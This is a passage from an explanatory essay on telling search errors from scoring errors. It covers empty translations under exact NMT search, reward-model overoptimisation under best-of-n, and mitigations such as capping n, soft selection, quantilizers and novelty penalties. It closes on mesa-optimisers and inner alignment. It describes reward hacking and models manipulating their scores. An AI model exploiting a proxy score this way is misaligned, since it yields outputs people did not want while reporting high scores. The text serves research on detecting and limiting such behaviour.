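A verdict of "scoring error" is more dependable than one of "search error". A scoring error means that the rule ranked a pair of outputs the wrong way round. A search error means only that the rule ranked one pair correctly, and other outputs, which may be terrible, could score higher still. For example, when the search covers only two actions, Mickey's broom pours one pail. Filling the cauldron and checking once would score higher, so the test finds a search error. If Mickey then buys a faster computer and the search covers all five actions, the broom floods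 the workshop, and a second test finds a scoring error. Both verdicts are correct, but acting on the first one alone makes the outcome worse.

### When nobody knows a better output

The test works with any output that is better than the system's, even an imperfect one. Ng also applies it to a program that learns to land a helicopter with its engine off but does it less well than a human pilot. The pilot's landing is presumably imperfect too. If the reward function (the scoring rule) gives the pilot's landing a higher score than the program's, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does.

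Some tasks have no pilot, but the designers can still look for search errors by running a much larger search on the same problem. If the larger search finds an output with a higher score, the smaller search made a search error by definition, and nobody has to judge whether the new output is good.

Finding a scoring error requires judging quality, which people can do by comparing the system's own candidates. In *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), Yan, Meng and colleagues had three professional translators rate the five translations that a machine-translation model scored highest, without showing them a correct translation. They used the ratings to check an automatic measure of how well a model ranks its candidates. If raters consistently prefer the fourth translation to the first, the scoring is faulty, even if nobody has written a better translation than either.

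### Raising the search budget

A second test is to keep the scoring rule fixed, raise the search budget step by step, and record both the score and the real quality of the output. If both rise, too little search was limiting the system. If the score rises while the quality falls, the extra search is probably finding outputs that the scoring rule overrates. The same test works for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

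The designers have to measure quality separately from the score. If Mickey recorded only the chance of a full cauldron, he would see it rise every time the budget increased and would have no reason to stop buying computers.

### Exact search in machine translation

The limiting case of this test is a search that always finds the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built such a search for neural machine translation (NMT), in which a neural network gives a probability to each possible next word of a translation. A translation's score is the product of its words' probabilities. Their network, a standard design of the time, chose from 32,000 words and word-pieces, so there are more possible translations of even up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe.

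Their exact search rules out nearly all of these without looking at them. Each extra word multiplies the score by a number below 1, so a partial translation's score can only fall as the translation grows. Ordinary beam search first supplies a complete translation, and its score becomes the threshold. The program then follows one branch of possible translations at a time and abandons it as soon as its score drops below the threshold. Whenever the program completes a higher-scoring translation, that score becomes the new threshold. In the speech example, with "I love robots" setting the threshold at 0.200, the program could drop a branch that began "I love cats" at 0.10, because adding words could not raise its score. At every step, the program tries ending the sentence before it tries adding another word, which often raises the threshold early.

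Stahlberg and Byrne translated all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set in this way. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Greedy search keeps one partial translation at each step, and beam search here keeps ten.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | Length ratio (about 1 is right) | BLEU |
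|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | none | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | none | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | none | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

The perfect search produced nearly worthless translations. For more than half of the sentences, the network's highest-scoring translation was empty. BLEU is only a proxy for quality, but we don't need a better measure to know that an empty translation is bad.

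Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever the search misses the translation that the model scores highest, whether or not a reader would want that translation. Beam search reached 30.3 BLEU while missing it in 57.7% of sentences, and finding it every time would have made the translations much worse. They conclude that ordinary neural machine translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they find unsatisfactory.

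They also tried other beam widths. A width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 but reduced search errors only from 57.68% to 53.62%, and wide beams lowered the BLEU score because the translations came out too short. Even at a width of 100, the search missed a higher-scoring translation for over half of the sentences, though the small improvement could have suggested that it was almost finished. A score that levels off is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the highest-scoring output.

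An empty translation can outscore a good one because a translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a good translation takes twenty steps and the network gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole translation scores 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. The empty translation takes one step, so it scores higher if the network gives ending at once a probability of 1.2%. That is only a small error as a forecast, and a program that sampled translations according to their probabilities would produce a blank about once in eighty attempts. But a program that always chose the highest-scoring translation would produce a blank every time. Longer sentences multiply more probabilities together, and the empty translation did score highest for almost all source sentences of more than 40 words or word-pieces. This can't be the whole explanation, since a better network would give ending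 at once a far lower probability. Stahlberg and Byrne mention several proposed causes, including noisy training data and badly calibrated probabilities.

To rule out empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source sentence. The exact search then produced a cluster of translations between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. The scoring favored short translations in general, and empty translations were the extreme case.

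They then fixed the length completely. When exact search had to match the length of the beam search's translation, both scored 37.0 BLEU, so beam search's remaining errors did not lower the BLEU score. When exact search had to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. The scoring rule is therefore reasonably good at comparing translations of the same length but very bad at comparing a short translation with a long one.

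With length normalisation, a common fix that divides the score by the number of words, exact search produced translations of about the right length, and its BLEU score rose from 27.2 to 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is still below ordinary beam search, which scored 37.0, and argue that the fix does not solve the fundamental problem. A gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence for that. The comparison also covers only 48.3% of the test set, because they gave up on any sentence that took over a day on one processor. The missing sentences probably include many of the long ones.

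Later translation models had the same fault to very different degrees. Yan and colleagues ran an exact search on a standard English–German model, and the empty translation scored highest for 64.7% of sentences. A deeper network, with 18 layers in the part that reads the source sentence, reduced this to 53.6%. Changes in training reduced it more. Training without label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct word to all the others, lowered the figure to 34.9%. Adding machine-made translations of the training sentences lowered it to 0.93%.

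Yan and colleagues warn against judging a model by its top-scoring translation alone, so the last figure doesn't show that the problem is solved. Two models could both score the empty translation highest, even if one ranked good translations just below it and the other ranked rubbish there. When Yan and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring translations, state-of-the-art models ranked them little better than chance. The study tested only translation models, so its results don't show whether today's large language models have the same fault. The range from 64.7% to 0.93% suggests that the answer would depend heavily on how the model was trained.

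### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Search greatly improved how well AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, played Go. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares the network playing without search, always choosing its most probable move, with the same network playing with a tree search at five seconds per move. The search follows many sequences of moves from the current position, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and averages the evaluations for each move.

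The network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search reached 5,185. Elo rates players by their results against one another, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. A gap of 2,130 would mean that the network alone wins fewer than one game in 100,000, though Elo is hardly reliable for gaps that large.

The network was the same both times, so the gain came from how the search used it. This is a rather crude budget test because it has only two settings and the selection rule changes between them. The search depends on the network's estimate of who will win, which the player without search does not use.

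Search probably helped here, but hurt in translation, because of how the network was trained. It played against itself using this kind of search, and Silver and colleagues adjusted it to predict the moves the search chose and the actual winners of the games. If the search led the network into positions it overrated, the network lost games, and the next round of training corrected the estimate. The translation network learned from existing translations, and nothing similar corrected its scores for the odd outputs that only an exhaustive search would find.

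### Deeper search and worse moves

Search can also make decisions worse in games. Many game programs use *minimax* search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, gives each position there a rough score, and works backwards, assuming each player makes their best move. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of artificial games in which looking further ahead makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

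In these games, every position where the choice matters has *m* correct moves and *n* wrong ones. Nau proved that, in nearly all cases, as the search gets deeper, the program's chance of choosing a correct move approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is the chance of choosing one at random. This happens because deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the moves get the same score, so the program has to choose between them at random.

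Beal found the effect at about the same time. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes the discovery as minimax amplifying the errors in the scores it starts from. According to Nau, chess and checkers don't appear to suffer from the effect. Beal's explanation, reported in *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004), is that in real games the positions one move away from a given position tend to have similar values, but in the artificial games they don't.

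Nau returned to the question thirty years later, with Luštrek and other colleagues, in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise the answer in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). The effect is strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the scores take only a few distinct values. It is not widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah.

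Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in the family of search methods that AlphaGo Zero uses. They proved that more search can lead to worse moves even when the score for every position is perfect. In their artificial games, the proportion of winning positions many moves ahead is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one. The search averages over those positions, so it gives the two moves nearly equal values. The theorem requires an extreme setting of the constant that controls how much the search explores moves that look poor. For a budget of 100 positions, the constant would have to be about 330, while the scores only run from −1 to 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments suggest that the effect occurs more widely in their games.

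When quality falls in a budget test, the cause may therefore be the way the search combines its scores rather than an error in the scoring rule. In Nau's games, the sign of this is that competing moves end up with equal scores, whereas in translation the winning output's score rose as quality fell. A designer who sees quality fall should check whether the scores still separate the candidates before rewriting the scoring rule.

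### Other ways to get the wrong verdict

The verification test has two possible results, search failure and scoring failure, but the system has five parts. The predictor is probably the part that most often makes the result misleading, because an action's expected score depends on the predictor as well as the scoring rule.

Suppose the broom's predictor puts the chance that one pail fills the cauldron at 0.995, when the true figure is 0.60, and correctly puts the chance for filling to the brim at 0.99. The broom pours one pail. Mickey would prefer it to fill to the brim, which scores lower, so the test reports a scoring error. But the error is in the predictor, not in the rule "1 if full, 0 if empty". Mickey could find this out by having the broom try each action a hundred times and applying the rule to the results. The averages would be about 0.60 and 0.99, which puts the two actions in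 the order Mickey prefers.

In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng deals with this by checking the predictor first. In his example, the predictor is a simulator in which a helicopter program learns to fly by minimising a cost. If the program flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the simulator is the problem. If it flies badly in both, he compares its cost with the human pilot's. A higher cost for the program points to a problem with the learning algorithm, and an equal or lower cost points to a problem with the cost function.

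Budget tests can also make a failure in one part look like a failure in the other. In the Wall experiment, a bad scoring rule could have produced the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the predictor. This particular confusion doesn't arise with translation networks, because the network's probability is the score and there is no separate forecast of what a translation will lead to.

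The better output may also be something the system was not allowed to do. For instance, V-JEPA 2's planner can only choose small movements of the gripper. If a person moved the cup into place in one long sweep and that scored higher, the test would count this as a search failure, even though the planner was not allowed to choose that action.

Finally, the people who choose the "better" output may be mistaken. Silver and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of expert Go players and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught. The first network predicted professional moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some opening sequences that professionals had not known. A designer who treated every professional move as the better output would probably have reported many scoring errors where the program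 was right. Go at least has a winner at the end of each game, which is a safer standard than an expert's opinion of a move.

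## Choosing how much search to apply to an imperfect score

A designer who has traced a fault to the scoring rule may not be able to fix it soon, because people's preferences are hard to write down and examples of them cost money to collect. In the meantime, she can still decide how hard the system searches.

### Best-of-n sampling and search pressure

Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* outputs, makes the search budget easy to adjust. With a language model, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any language model. It also warns that a larger *n* may make it easier to find outputs that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

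For example, suppose an output's proxy score is the share of all possible outputs that it beats, so scores run evenly from 0 to 1. An output's true value equals its proxy score, except that the top-scoring 1% are exploits with a true value of 0. This proxy would pass most tests, because it ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly. But the program returns an exploit whenever at least one is among the *n* outputs, which has probability 1 − 0.99^*n*.

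| *n* | Search pressure (nats) | Chance of returning an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 9.6% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% | 0.999 | under 0.001 |

When the program chooses from ten outputs, it usually picks a good one that scores just below the exploits, but when it chooses from a thousand, there is almost always an exploit for it to pick.

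*Search pressure* here means how far selection has moved the program's outputs away from what the language model would produce unselected. A single random output has a proxy rank *u* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has the density *nu*^(*n*−1), which piles up near 1 as *n* grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected distribution from the unselected one is

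$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so pressure is measured in nats. Once *n* is large, each tenfold increase in *n* adds only about 2.3 nats. The formula doesn't depend on what the score measures, so best-of-16 applies 1.8 nats of pressure whether the reward model is excellent or useless.

### Selecting noise and selecting exploits

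Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of several ways this can happen. Two of them matter most for choosing *n* because they call for different responses.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An output with a high score probably has a high value and a lucky error. On average, the true value is the score multiplied by

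$$\frac{\text{Var(value)}}{\text{Var(value)} + \text{Var(error)}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The designer gets an output worth half its score on average, but more search still gets her a more valuable one. If this were the only problem, she could raise *n* as far as her budget allowed.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the search reaches outputs for which the score no longer tracks value, so more search does harm. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training examples, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a strong search will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. The worthless 1% in the table are exploits of this kind, and so were the empty translations that exhaustive search found.

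A fall in true value as *n* rises is therefore evidence of extremal Goodhart, though not conclusive evidence. The formula for noise assumes that very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, noise alone can also lower the true value.

The classification also includes *causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart. In the causal case, for example, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so choosing longer answers doesn't make them more informative. In the adversarial case, the system that produces the outputs manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

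### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring the effect requires many judgments of quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected outputs by their proxy scores and recorded the gold reward.

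The gold reward first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, this curve fitted the results for best-of-*n*:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down. The peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β, so halving β doubles the height. At twice the peak's *d*, where the divergence is four times as large, the gain is gone and a single random output would have done as well. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterward.

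Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for other sizes. More training labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues link the loss in α mainly to noise and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. That would mean larger reward models are harder to exploit.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn a higher proxy score. Its curve has log *d* in place of the second *d*, and it needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so a designer can't assume that a number of nats that is safe for one method is safe for the other. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that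 the reinforcement learning curve also fitted methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy much sooner. It started out better and gained less from selection.

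Two sizes are a small sample, and other work from 2022 found less orderly behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found that, across a varied set of reinforcement-learning environments, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some environments, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. Such a drop can't be predicted by extending a smooth curve from weaker systems.

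The gold reward was also only a model's output. The experiment measured how far the proxy departed from that model's labels, but not how far those labels differed from what people really want. Both gaps are present with human labels, so the true decline could start earlier than the curves show.

### The hacking threshold

The natural place to stop is the peak of the curve, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the *hacking threshold* in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition covers any selection method with a setting, such as *n*, where increasing the setting raises both the average proxy score and the divergence. Reward hacking occurs if increasing the setting beyond some value makes the average true reward lower than it was at that value, while the proxy score and the divergence continue to rise. In the invented example, the threshold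 is at *n* = 9 or 10, which tie at 0.814.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as search gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that stronger search consistently favours higher proxy scores. They also convert proxy scores to ranks *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, which doesn't change which output wins. Best-of-*n* meets the second condition. For example, when *n* goes from 10 to 20, an output's probability of selection changes by a factor of 2*u*^10, which increases with *u*.

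One turning point at most leaves four possible patterns:

| Pattern | Average true reward as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

At large *n*, drawing more samples raises true reward if true reward is still rising with proxy score at the very top of the proxy ranking, and lowers it if true reward is falling there. Khalaf and colleagues use the very bottom of the ranking in the same way to predict whether the first increases in *n* help or hurt, but this can mislead because *n* starts at 1 and best-of-2 already favours the upper half.

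The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward rises from 0.110 at *n* = 1 to 0.130 at *n* = 2, falls to 0.088 at *n* = 7, and then keeps rising, reaching 0.101 at *n* = 10, so it has two turning points. The proof seems to go wrong where it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with *n*. For best-of-*n*, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, as it does in the example with 1% exploits. Many real scores may meet this condition, but a designer would have to check.

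Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the threshold. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the true reward *r*(*u*) at each rank, and solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which average true reward changes with *n*, so it is zero at a peak. For the example with 1% exploits, the solution is about 9.5, which HedgeTune would round to a whole number. If the curve can turn more than once, the algorithm might return a lower peak or even a trough. Plotting the whole curve from the same sample would take almost no extra computation and would show whether this had happened.

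### Capping the number of samples

The simplest response is to fix *n* at the threshold and change nothing else. The designer still needs true scores for the calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use, or from a language model acting as judge, but either one brings its own errors. A single cap will also probably be too high for prompts where the score is easy to exploit and too low for those where it is sound.

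Researchers disagree about whether a well-chosen cap is good enough. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-*n* gets worse once *n* passes a critical value. They also find that even with the ideal *n*, best-of-*n* matches the best possible method only under a strict condition on how often the language model produces good outputs. However, Sriraman and Block (2026) conclude in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that no other selection method does substantially better than best-of-*n* with the right *n*.

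Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead use the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen output is truly better than a random one from the language model. They argue that the size of a reward may mean little because reward models learn from comparisons that show only which of two outputs is better.

This is reasonable for a chatbot whose worst answer is merely unhelpful, but less so when some outputs are disastrous, because a win rate counts a disaster as one loss. In the invented example, if each exploit were worth −100 instead of 0, the win rates would stay the same, because exploits were already the worst outputs. But the average true value would be about −0.5 at *n* = 1 and −8.7 at *n* = 10, so the best choice would be not to select at all.

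Even for win rates, the cap can be low. Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee in which the term for harm from hacking grows roughly as *n* times the share of typical pairs that the score gets wrong. With the example's 2% error, this term reaches 1 at *n* = 50, and the guarantee then places no limit on how low the win rate can fall.

### Softening the selection

A designer can also keep a large *n* but not always pick the highest-scoring output. *Soft best-of-n* draws *n* outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(λ × score). When λ is 0, the score has no influence, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. With λ = 10 and two outputs that score 0.9 and 1.0, it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

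In the example with 1% exploits, setting λ to 10 keeps the chance of an exploit near 9.5% however many outputs the program draws. The average true value settles at about 0.81, close to the best that capping can achieve. Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 responses from a small language model, using a proxy that was wrong only about the highest-scoring responses. Even when it was wrong about just the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. However, the designer now has to tune both *n* and λ, and she needs true scores to do it.

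Sriraman and Block propose the simpler rule of choosing at random among the top 1/*M* of the outputs. A system that uses this rule is called a *quantilizer*. They prove a guarantee for it that does not get worse as *n* grows. With *M* = 10, the program in the example still returns an exploit 10% of the time, but its other picks all come from ranks 0.90 to 0.99, so the average true value is 0.85.

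The drawback is that the program limits its search even when the score is right. If there were no exploits, choosing from the top tenth would average at most 0.95, while best-of-*n* would approach 1. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-*n* to remain the usual method wherever designers can tolerate a decline at large *n*.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Softening treats all high-scoring outputs alike, though some of their scores are more reliable than others. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those it was trained on. *Pessimism* means valuing an uncertain option near the low end of what it might be worth, so an output is chosen only if it has both a high score and some reason to believe that score.

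Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the selected outputs as a whole. Their algorithm accepts or rejects samples so that the final distribution stays close to the language model's own, and they prove that its performance does not fall as *n* grows beyond a certain point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its performance held steady while that of best-of-*n* declined. But in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider it too conservative, because it holds back good outputs that are only slightly unusual and often fails to beat best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*.

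Yu and colleagues penalise each output separately. They train a second network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. This network predicts the features well on familiar text but makes larger errors on unfamiliar text. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and picks the output with the highest result. They call the method *caution* because it penalises the same kind of error that reinforcement-learning researchers have long rewarded to encourage exploration.

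They tested it with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and up to 512 outputs per problem. The second network had seen only GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best *n*, followed by the percentage at *n* = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
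|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on all three sets but did not eliminate it. On the two harder sets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model, so the score still made results worse after the correction. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model was not capable enough to judge these problems and favored answers that only looked careful.

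The paper's own examples also suggest that the penalty partly rewards tidy formatting. On one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Format is a useful clue to an answer's quality on these tests, but it may not be on tasks where bad outputs look ordinary.

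The extra computation is modest, about the same as running the reward model, and the second network needs prompts but no human labels. Versions of this network that reproduced the features more accurately worked worse, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar text too well to distinguish it from familiar text.

The larger problem is that good ideas can be unfamiliar too. A strong penalty on novelty might have kept AlphaGo Zero from finding its new openings, and it would defeat the purpose of a system like AlphaEvolve.

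### Repairing the score

The remaining choice is to improve the score itself, which usually means collecting more labels. Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but could not describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. With *M* labelled comparisons and a search pressure of *K* nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

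$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the information in the labels and the search pressure limits what a designer can gain, so increasing only the larger one doesn't help. With few labels, for example, a stronger search gains nothing. Aouad and colleagues conclude that search pressure should grow in step with log *M*.

If the peak gain is proportional to the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, repairing the score takes a lot of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about 40%. To double it, the designer would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

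Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The square-root law fitted the peaks closely, while growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. The gold rewards also came from a model, so this experiment has the same limitation as the one from 2022.

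In their theoretical model, strong search never makes things worse if it uses the best possible proxy. This proxy scores each output by its expected true reward given the labels, so an output the labels give no information about gets an average score. As search increases, the gain levels off and does not fall. Under this model, a decline is a sign that the proxy gives confident high scores the labels don't support.

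The source of the new labels may therefore matter more than their number. Gao and colleagues consider retraining the reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning, each time with fresh labels on the outputs the search has reached by then. Under some simplifying assumptions, this adds β*d* log *k* to the final reward. The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, and retraining does not address ordinary noise. Additional rounds also help less and less, since going from four rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to four.

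## Looking for a scoring rule inside a trained network

Capping the search, penalising unfamiliar outputs and collecting more labels all assume that the designer can access the score, but a neural network that learned its behaviour in training may not contain one.

Suppose Mickey gives up on his planner and trains a network to control the broom. The network takes a camera image and outputs a movement. Whenever the cauldron is full, separate code gives a reward of 1, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the movements leading up to the reward become more likely in similar situations. After a few million attempts, Mickey stops training. He now has a *trained policy*, a network that maps situations to actions, with no scoring rule written in its code.

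If he deletes the reward code, the broom behaves exactly as before, whereas his original program could not have compared any two actions without U. The reward influenced the network's parameters during training, but the finished network does not use it. The network may have learned to run its own search with its own score, or it may have learned a large set of responses that involve no score.

### Training that produces a search

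Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define what it would mean for training to produce a search. They call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an optimiser, because the definition concerns its internal structure. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched for a design that would, but the cap does no searching itself.

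The training algorithm is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the score it searches by the *base objective*. If the trained network also runs a search, they call it a *mesa-optimiser* (other writers say "inner optimiser") and call its score the *mesa-objective*. Nobody writes the mesa-objective directly; training keeps whatever objective produced good results in the training environment, and that objective may differ from the base objective in other environments.

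In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent with the objective "reach a door" and an agent with the objective "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the network's own objective to the training score *inner alignment*, and matching the training score to what the designers want *outer alignment*. Even if Mickey wrote a perfect reward, he would have solved only outer alignment.

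Why would training build a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training can spend *P* bits in total. Building a network that applies *x* bits of its own each time it runs costs *f*(*x*) of them, and training has to spread the remainder over *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Each situation then receives

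$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, let *P* be 10,000, let each bit of built-in search cost 100 bits of training, and let the network have room for at most 100 bits of search. (These numbers are made up.)

| Number of situations | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation with full search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

When a network is trained on ten mazes, memorising the routes works better than building a maze solver, but the reverse is true with a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model makes questionable simplifying assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect more inner search in systems trained on a wide range of tasks.

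They also argue that training can favour search over memorised rules, because it tends to favour simple networks, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because memorised rules are quick to run.

This is all theoretical. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

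### The case against inner search

One weakness of the argument from length is that short programs are often slow. For example, a program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order is among the shortest sorting programs to write and among the slowest to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, points out that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't look for the shortest program. It adjusts a network of fixed size, which might have room for 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct rule, so the post predicts that bundles of heuristics will win in most cases.

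The post allows for exceptions, such as randomised mazes, which have so few regularities to exploit that search may be the best method available to a network. The argument also doesn't cover control without search. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and acts on the difference, without evaluating any alternatives. The setting is still a target that anybody can change, so a system can have a separable goal without searching.

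John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion below the post, partly over the meaning of "search". The post uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth uses it for any general-purpose method that takes in an objective and returns a plan that scores well on it. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into smaller ones and drawing analogies, and they evaluate few complete solutions, but Wentworth still counts this as search.

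His definition is more useful for finding a scoring rule, because an engineer might be able to replace an objective that a procedure takes as an input. The efficiency argument is also much weaker against this kind of search, though it seems strong against the idea that a network enumerates thousands of plans in a single pass. A language model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers runs its network again for every word, so it can use far more than 50 steps.

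### Reward and what the policy pursues

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that if a trained network has a goal, that goal is usually not reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

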